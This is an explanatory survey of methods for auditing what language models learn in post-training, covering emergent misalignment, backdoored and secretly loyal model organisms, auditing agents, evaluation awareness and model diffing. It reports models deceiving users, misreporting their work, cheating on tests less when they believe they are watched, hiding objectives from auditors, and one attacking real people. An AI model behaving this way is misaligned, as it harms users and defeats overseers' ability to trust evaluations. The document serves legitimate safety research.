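# Methods for analysing what a model has learned after post-training

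## What post-training changes and what can be examined

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, but it can also teach the model things that nobody intended. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they don't design the mechanisms the model learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases developers don't understand these mechanisms either. Researchers have therefore developed methods for finding out what a model has learned. Some need only a chat window, while others need the model's weights and a copy of the model from before post-training.

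### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps.

Inside the model, the computation passes through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector of (typically) several thousand numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score for each vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

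$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user of the model sets the temperature $T$. At $T=1$ the software samples from the model's own probabilities, and when $T$ is close to zero it almost always takes the top-scoring token. Because of the sampling, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, so one transcript is a single draw from a distribution.

The weights are the numbers that determine this computation. Training changes them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt, while the model computes new activations each time. The model processes a chat like any other sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Someone who controls those markers can do some useful things that an ordinary user can't.

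### What the stages of post-training adjust

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, names George W. Bush and then rambles about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, but post-training changed how the model used it.

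Supervised fine-tuning uses example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which makes each token of the example more probable given the ones before it. This teaches the question-and-answer format, and it also pushes up whatever else happens to be in the examples.

Preference training works on whole responses. People (or other models) compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer usually uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which one a person would prefer. The language model then generates responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a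 reward model. Both methods give the model negative examples as well as positive ones, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't. A reward model only approximates what people want, so training a language model on its scores rewards any bias it has.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each attempt, for example by running a unit test or checking a number against the known answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment against a program. Because the program checks only the result, an attempt that passes the test by a trick gets the same reward as a genuine solution.

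Lambert's elicitation theory is that post-training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already had. One of his examples is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers updated essentially just the post-training. But he expects the theory to hold only for light post-training. Post-training used about 5% of DeepSeek R1's total compute, and the share has grown since. If post-training has mostly changed when a model uses an old ability, a search for new parts inside the model may find nothing.

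### A narrow flaw that spread

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) best show why such examination is worthwhile in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each training response was code with a security vulnerability, with no comment or explanation, and the requests never mentioned security. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on tasks outside the training set.

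The researchers expected this result, but they were surprised by how the tuned model answered questions unrelated to code. It suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and told another, who wanted philosophical thoughts about AI, that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. To measure it, they asked the model eight open-ended questions, sampled answers at temperature 1, and had GPT-4o grade each answer for harm from 0 to 100, after a similar grader had filtered out incoherent ones. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% with the later GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

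(The 20% is a rate on selected questions. It does not estimate how often ordinary users would meet such an answer, and Betley and colleagues themselves caution that their tests may not predict harm in practice.)

Follow-up experiments show that a tester who asks sensible questions in an ordinary format could miss this misalignment. GPT-4o also became misaligned when fine-tuned on 14,927 number sequences instead of code, but mainly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The sequences had been generated by a model instructed to be evil. Asking the insecure-code models to answer as Python strings raised the rate of misaligned answers in all of them, including some that had looked fine on the plain questions. The researchers were also able to train a model to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger word.

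The cause of this effect is not yet known. One explanation was that it depends on earlier alignment training, which might have given the model a concept of "misaligned" behaviour that it could then adopt. Betley and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no such training, and found misaligned answers there too. These answers were hard to classify because the fine-tuned model answered every question in code, and insecure code is hard to distinguish from a misaligned answer written in code. Still, the comparison with the same model trained on secure code is clear evidence against the explanation.

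### Four things a model may have learned

A model can learn several kinds of things in post-training, and a method that detects one kind can miss another. The model may acquire *knowledge*, such as who was president in 2006, or a *capability*, something it can do if a prompt calls for it. It may also acquire a *tendency*, something it does unprompted at some rate, or an *objective*, an aim that explains several tendencies and predicts what the model will do in situations that training never covered.

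GPT-4o could surely have written vulnerable code on request before Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code, so their training mostly changed a tendency. Whether it also changed an objective is harder to say, because the same behaviour can fit many objectives. In a control experiment, they trained another model on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class. Unlike the first model, this one did not become broadly misaligned. The answers in the two training sets were the same, so reading the code alone would not have distinguished the two models. When the user had asked for vulnerable code, the answers fit the aim of doing what the user wants; otherwise, they fit the aim of quietly harming the user. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the intent implied by the training data matters more than the content.

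To study objectives under controlled conditions, researchers build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known behaviour so that they can check a method's findings against it. The reward-model sycophant recurs throughout the literature. Marks and colleagues trained it in 2025 to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in every recipe or for needless decimal places, and to conceal that it does so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B.

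The replication tests whether the model learned separate habits or a general objective. Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing the biases of reward models. They then used DPO to reward it for exploiting 46 of these biases, leaving five others out of this second stage. The resulting model exploited those five as well. Separate habits would not explain this, but an objective of scoring well with reward models would, since the documents described which responses they score highly. When supervised fine-tuning replaced DPO, the behaviour carried over less well to the held-out biases, so the training method seems to affect whether a model learns habits or an objective. Even the DPO result is not conclusive, because a model that had learned to do whatever the documents describe would also exploit the five held-out biases.

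### What an investigator can get hold of

Which of these things an investigator can detect depends on what they can reach.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Text output | Asking questions, staging scenarios, comparing two models' answers |
| Control of the chat format | Fixing the first words of an answer, moving or dropping the turn markers, letting the model write the user's turn |
| Logits | Computing how probable a given answer is, comparing or amplifying two models' next-token scores |
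| Activations | Reading what the model represents at a token, comparing it with the base model, steering |
| Weights | Measuring what training changed, and training the model further |
| Training data | Searching for the examples behind a behaviour |

"Black-box" usually means access to inputs and outputs alone, and "white-box" means full access to the internals. "Grey-box" is best avoided because writers define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for partial access to internals, such as log-probabilities and some activations, along with the ability to fine-tune. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, system prompts and tool records of a deployed system, but not to any internals. Writers also classify training data differently. *AI Forensics* counts it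 as white-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate "outside-the-box" category.

Logits let a tester measure the probability of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear in samples. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. With logits, the tester can feed in that answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens in a single pass through the model. However, this gives the probability of only one exact wording, which the tester has to think of first. Betley and colleagues similarly used log-probabilities on a Qwen model to check every ten training steps how probable misaligned choices had become, because sampled answers gave a coarser measure.

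Outside auditors often get only text output, and only at the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that an auditor who can't get access to the model's internals might ask for more data or compute instead. This is a sensible trade when looking for a rare behaviour, since more samples help to find it. It is less clear how many samples would distinguish two objectives that lead to the same answers on every prompt the auditor tries.

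### Comparing with the model before training

Even with full access to a model, an examiner must decide where to look. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that standard evaluations test for what their designers thought of, and nobody writing an evaluation for a coding model would have thought to ask about enslaving humans. Comparing the tuned model with its base model narrows the search, because anything the model learned in post-training must show up as a difference between the two, and everything they share can be set aside. Anthropic compares this to checking a new edition of an encyclopedia with a change tracker instead of rereading the whole thing.

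Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses mechanisms the base model already has, which also supports comparing the post-trained model with its base model. But the comparison won't reveal a flaw that was already in the base model. It will show intended changes mixed in with unintended ones, and someone has to sort them. The investigator also needs access to the base model, which for a closed commercial system usually means working at the company that made it.

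This is called model diffing, after the "diffs" that programmers use to review changes to software. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the problem to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group under Chris Olah that hoped to audit a new model by reviewing how it differed from one already in use. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post, gives an early public description of model diffing as a way to follow how a model changes during training, in terms of high-level concepts. Some people still use the term only for changes inside the model, while others also use it for differences in behaviour, as in the 2026 work on simple baselines.

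The same 2019 post describes the auditing game. One researcher modifies a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second researcher must identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The version now used for language models places fewer limits on tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a red team building a model with a known alignment problem, which auditors then try to uncover. Marks and colleagues made the reward-model sycophant for such a game, with four human teams as the auditors.

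How informative a game of this kind is depends on the model organism used in it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that the organism should develop in roughly the same way as the real problem, because its internal representations are then more likely to match those of a model with the real problem. A flaw learned from a few thousand near-identical examples may leave much clearer traces in a model than the same flaw learned over long and varied training.

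## Testing behaviour with prompts, scenarios and auditing agents

The most direct way to compare a tuned model with its base model is to put both in the same situations and count how often each shows a given behaviour. This requires only their text output. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment this way, using eight questions and a grader. It is hard to choose the situations, since nobody can try them all, and to judge how strongly a count of zero suggests that the behaviour is absent.

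### From a behaviour to a rate

A behavioural test starts with a definition of the behaviour that is precise enough for two people reading the same transcript to agree on whether the behaviour is there. "Drops a correct answer after the user objects twice without giving a reason" could work, but "sycophancy" is too vague. The tester then writes scenarios that could elicit the behaviour, or has a language model write them, and samples several answers to each. Another language model, called an LLM judge, usually scores the transcripts against the definition. The tester also runs the same scenarios on the base model, because a 20% rate in the tuned model is only evidence of an effect from post-training if the base model's rate is lower.

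Capabilities and tendencies need different test scenarios. To test a capability, the tester asks for the behaviour directly and provides examples, tools and extra attempts, because one success shows that the model can do it. Failure is weaker evidence, since a better prompt might have worked. To test a tendency, the tester can't ask for the behaviour, and the scenario has to leave the model free to behave well or badly. The result is the rate of bad behaviour across a chosen set of scenarios, and harsher scenarios give a higher rate for the same model.

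Grading also introduces errors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated monitor to detect cheating in its tests and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified by hand to see how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI reports the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

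Human readers make mistakes too. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a chance to cheat, then skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed wrong at first, because the model's account made its solutions sound legitimate. On closer inspection, the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and the grader was right.

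### Petri and Bloom

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use auditing agents to do it. Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, starts from a seed instruction that describes in ordinary language what to probe. For example, a seed might give the model private information that could clear someone of blame. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario by writing the system prompt, playing the user, and inventing tools and their results. The target (the model under test) replies, and the auditor uses the reply to choose its next move. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to try another approach, or write the first words of the target's answer. A judge model then scores the transcript on dimensions such as deception of the user, and researchers read the transcripts that stand out.

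In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran all 181 seeds once on every target, and three judge models scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Grok 4 scored high on deceiving users. Researchers who read the transcripts found a pattern of the model taking actions nobody had requested, then misrepresenting them when questioned. A model's ranking is more informative than its absolute score, which depends on how many seeds give the target an opportunity to deceive. Using three judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but their scores still need to be checked against human judgments.

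The current major version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026. Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral. The new version separates the auditor from the target, so users can swap or modify either one, and connects to Bloom, another open-source tool.

Bloom is for measurement, whereas Petri is for exploration. Its input is a description of one behaviour, with example transcripts if the researcher has any, and its output is a rate. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

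1. An agent reads the description and works out what the behaviour is and how it might arise.
2. It writes detailed scenarios, each with a user, a system prompt and an environment.
3. An agent plays out the scenarios with the target, simulating the user and any tools.
4. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and a second judge summarises the whole suite.

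Bloom's main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Each run generates new scenarios, so the rate is hard to interpret without the configuration that produced it.

Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom on ten model organisms, each a Claude model with a system prompt telling it to behave in some odd way. They ran 50 conversations with each and 50 with the same model minus the instruction. Bloom separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one with the instruction. A tester who had looked only at the model organism would have seen a high rate and blamed the wrong cause. (A quirk from a system prompt is probably easier to bring out than one from training, which a model may show only in a few contexts,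 so nine out of ten is a generous estimate of what Bloom would find after post-training.)

They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The sample is small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by looking at mistakes made by these same two models, as they point out. But agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores, which is where it matters for a threshold of 7. Across five separate runs on the same transcript, the Claude judges' scores hardly ever changed, while GPT-5's varied a good deal.

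The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of judge. One model organism became peppier as a conversation went on. Its average score was about 1 point above the ordinary model's when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points above when other auditors ran the same scenarios. So a low rate may mean that the target rarely shows a behaviour, or that the auditor was bad at eliciting it. An adaptive auditor also holds a different conversation with each model, which makes it harder to compare a tuned model with its base. Bloom has a fixed mode for such comparisons, which gives every model the same single prompt but misses any behaviour that takes several turns to appear.

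### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction $p$ of conversations. The chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $n$ at 1,000, the probability that no sample shows the behaviour is $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$.

The same formula gives the most that a clean result can rule out. After zero cases in $n$ samples, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

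$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 samples, the bound is about 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would still have about 3,000 cases daily.

Comparing two models needs more samples than most people would guess. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many samples from each model:

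$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A tester needs about 200 samples per model to detect that post-training has raised the rate of a behaviour from 10% to 20%, and about 2,300 per model to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

A judge's false alarms also become a bigger problem as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 transcripts, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 transcripts there will be about a hundred false alarms and one real case, and someone has to read through the flagged transcripts to find it.

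All of this assumes that the samples are independent, but a thousand answers to ten scenarios are not. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some brought out the behaviour nearly every time and others almost never did. Repeating a scenario that almost never brings it out adds very little, so running new scenarios is usually better. The bound of $3/n$ also applies only to the kinds of prompts that the tester sampled. A behaviour can appear in most conversations of one unusual kind and never elsewhere.

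### A narrow secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors detect this sort of behaviour. They built versions of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that are secretly loyal to one politician. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encourages the user. Otherwise it acts as a normal assistant. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1% of conversations involving a different politician.

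The auditors worked at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, from asking the model directly to fixing the first words of its answer, with 30 answers per technique. They then manually checked every answer the judge flagged. The table shows the share of the 150 answers at each level that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
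|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The third row is the most discouraging, because these auditors knew what kind of user to imitate and still found nothing. They didn't know whom that user should support. By Lamerton and Roger's intervals, zero out of 150 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, and zero out of 30 for a single technique is consistent with up to 11%. The original Qwen models never gave a false positive in this test, so even the small percentages in the fourth row are a real signal, but only for an auditor who already suspects the right person.

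Petri did no better without that knowledge. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits on each model at each level, and scored the transcripts both with Petri's judge and by hand. When the auditor didn't know who the politician was, the judge gave the loyal models scores close to the original models', and the human readers found no sign of the loyalty in any transcript.

When the auditor had full information, the judge's scores didn't consistently separate the loyal version of the 7B model from the original, but the human readers found loyal behaviour in half of the loyal version's transcripts. The judge was scoring general qualities, such as whether a transcript was concerning or facilitated terrorism. A model with no loyalty can score high on those if it goes along with an extreme user.

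But manual reading had the same weakness. Readers marked loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of transcripts from the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty to find, compared with 40% for the loyal version. Neither the judge nor the readers could tell a loyal model from a pliable one by looking at that model alone. Adding a control did help. Lamerton and Roger repeated the full-knowledge audit of the 7B model with four other politicians, and the politician it was loyal to stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the five simpler techniques, the detection rate was 18% for that politician and between 4% and 8% for the others.

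Researchers could also extend such a control into a search by trying every plausible politician with every plausible condition. With 100 politicians and 100 conditions, this would take 200,000 audits at 20 per combination.

The judges' errors in this study were mostly false alarms. In the audits with the five simpler techniques, the judge flagged 106 answers across all models, and a manual check confirmed 71 of them, a precision of 67%. Lamerton and Roger used a separate judge to measure how often the loyalty appeared in test conversations. It matched hand labels in 45 of 50 cases, and all five mistakes were false alarms.

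A less obvious error in the other direction came from that second judge, which sometimes refused to score a turn because of its content. This happened in under 1% of turns, but 83% of the lasting refusals came from conversations designed to bring the loyalty out. The same problem occurs in Petri, which now keeps a transcript that the judge refuses to score but records no value for it, according to Meridian Labs' version history. A tester who averages the remaining scores may be leaving out the worst conversations.

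Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, on fairly small models, and they think white-box methods may do better. Auditors who received the activation condition learned that it had three parts, the third of which was evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. This detail matters well beyond the study of loyalties.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that somebody is testing it. It is the main threat to the validity of behavioural tests because more samples don't correct for it. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, more samples only make the estimate of its behaviour in tests more precise.

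Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Neo Research also found the ability to recognise tests in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

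The 96% figure counts cases where the model merely raises the possibility that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that gives lower numbers. Anthropic used interpretability tools to read the internal state of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that neither measure shows how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. If a model recognised every test but behaved the same regardless, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, its awareness would not harm the results.

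A tester can measure invariance from behaviour alone by holding the task fixed, changing only what the model has reason to believe about being tested, and comparing how often the behaviour occurs. peralice did this with a coding task that offers an opportunity to cheat, adding a line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the line was the one that had looked most telling in earlier tests.

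*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, studied six models on long agent tasks in which the agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective had a large effect, with the correct objective raising the success rate and an incorrect one lowering it. These results may be consistent with the finding above despite the apparent conflict, because peralice's line also mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour, which comes close to giving away the objective. Separating the two effects for Fable 5.2 would take another run with a line that only announces a test.

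Hsu and Arnesen also compared the evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, whereas the usual worry is that models do better when tested. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so a tester can't correct for it by assuming that every score is too favourable.

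The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Researchers also revised the seeds, adding specific names and places and moving opportunities for bad behaviour to later, less conspicuous points in the conversation. On Claude models, the two changes together lowered the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3% in relative terms. The classifier alone lowered it by 37.2%, and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. These figures count only awareness that the model puts into words. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

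Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the environment, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results, from clues in the task itself. A scenario that tests whether a model will abuse unusual authority has to give it unusual authority, and this alone may look suspicious. Making scenarios subtler can also make the results harder to interpret. After the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts showed that some of them had missed the opportunity among the mundane material rather than chosen not to act, which a tester could not have learned from the scores alone.

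Dish, an add-on to Petri 3.0, runs the target with the same system prompt and surrounding software it has in deployment. This should remove many of the artificial details, although the auditor still has to invent the people and events.

A model might take even a perfectly realistic setting for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that its targets were simulated. Its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm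 real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

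## Describing how two models' answers differ

In an open-ended comparison, an investigator sends the same ordinary prompts to two models and looks for any systematic difference between their answers. Every test described so far starts with something specific to look for, even if it is only a sentence in a seed instruction. Open-ended comparison needs only the models' text output, so an outsider can use it on two versions of a closed commercial model. It produces a list of hypotheses in plain English, such as "the tuned model gives shorter answers", which the investigator still has to check.

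### Asking a language model to list the differences

Few people could keep track of patterns across a thousand pairs of answers, so a language model reads them first. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, uses GPT-4o to propose axes on which the models differ, such as formal to friendly, from small batches of paired answers. Two judge models then decide which answer in each pair is further along each axis. VibeCheck drops axes that the judges disagree about or that barely separate the models, and generates new ones to explain the pairs whose answers it still can't tell apart. On conversations from real users, the resulting axes could be used to predict which of two models had written an answer with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

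Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 human annotators, who had described how GPT-3.5's answers differ from people's. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed two, one of which was that GPT may make up facts. The researchers attribute the misses to the model that proposes the axes, which is itself a GPT model and may not detect GPT's weaknesses.

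Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues adapted this approach in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
3. The software replaces the models' names with a placeholder, converts each difference into a vector that reflects its meaning, and groups similar vectors into clusters. The placeholder keeps "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" in the same cluster.
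4. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis, which the software attributes to the model that most of the cluster's differences point to. It discards any cluster where that majority is below 65%.
5. An LLM judge checks each hypothesis against the original 1,000 pairs, and then checks the ones that pass against answers to 500 new prompts.

The new prompts guard against patterns that appeared in the first set by chance.

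### Reading the answers with a third model

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found differences between two models' answers by passing both sets through a third "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. They analysed the reader's activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called latents, and ideally each stands for one concept. This SAE has 65,536 latents, most with a short description written by a language model.

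The method runs each answer through a reader model and records which of the reader's latents are active on the answer's tokens. It then compares how often each latent appears in the two models' answers, and a language model summarises the latents with the largest differences as hypotheses. The method needs access only to the reader's internals, so it can compare closed models. Using it, Jiang and colleagues found that Grok 4 clarifies ambiguities in a question more often than nine other leading models. The method cost between a half and an eighth as much as the language-model pipelines they compared it with, partly because the reader processes each answer only once, however many comparisons follow.

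When Kempf and colleagues tested this method against their own, they gave the reader the prompt as well as the answer, but still counted only the latents active on the answer. Jiang and colleagues had given the reader only the answers. The change is important because "yes, you should" means something quite different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend.

### Scoring a hypothesis

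To score a hypothesis $h$, the judge reads a prompt and both answers, in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis is about. It picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge picks the predicted model on prompt $i$, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. Over $n$ prompts, Kempf and colleagues define

$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}{n} \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}$$

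Frequency is how often the hypothesis applies, and accuracy is how often it identifies the right model when it applies. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

One of their test models was Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. The language-model pipeline produced the hypothesis that the tuned model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". Its frequency was 3.4% and its accuracy 100%. So the judge found a difference on 17 of the 500 new prompts, and it picked the tuned model all 17 times. (Seventeen out of 17 is still a small sample, and a true accuracy of about 84% could plausibly have produced it.)

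Earlier work, including that of Jiang and colleagues, combined the two quantities into a single difference in frequency. In the notation above, this is

$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

The combined score for the harmful-advice hypothesis is 0.034. The same pipeline also reported that the tuned model's answers were much shorter, with a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, which gives 0.73. Sorting by the combined score would therefore rank length far above harmful advice. The score can also be the same for a rare difference that always identifies the right model and a common one that is barely better than chance. For example, a frequency of 10% with perfect accuracy and a frequency of 100% with 55% accuracy both give 0.1.

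Kempf and colleagues added two ratings from 1 to 5, each averaged over three language models. Interestingness measures how valuable the difference would be to a researcher if it were real. Abstraction ranges from single words and punctuation (1) to general habits of reasoning or interaction (5). The table shows some of the hypotheses from their three comparisons.

| Models | Method | Hypothesis, in brief | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
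|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | LLM | Tuned model gives harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | LLM | Tuned model's answers are much shorter | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Tuned model gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice, often as a simple, overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Tuned model uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
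| Gemini | LLM | Preview version organises information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini | SAE | Preview version uses more of the characters that draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| Gemma | LLM | Tuned model's answers are much shorter | 97.3% | 83.0% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma | LLM | Tuned model confidently makes things up | 72.0% | 26.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The interestingness ratings look unreliable. The plain statement that a model gives dangerous advice scored 2.67, while an odd hypothesis about connecting words scored 4.33. How often a hypothesis applies also depends heavily on its wording. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but the SAE hypothesis also covers advice that is merely counter-intuitive, and it applied to 86 prompts instead of 17.

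### What the two methods found

Both methods detected the harmful advice in the Qwen model, but only the language-model pipeline reported that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens before fine-tuning to 68 after. This difference could also distort the SAE method's other results, because every latent has more chances to be active in a longer answer.

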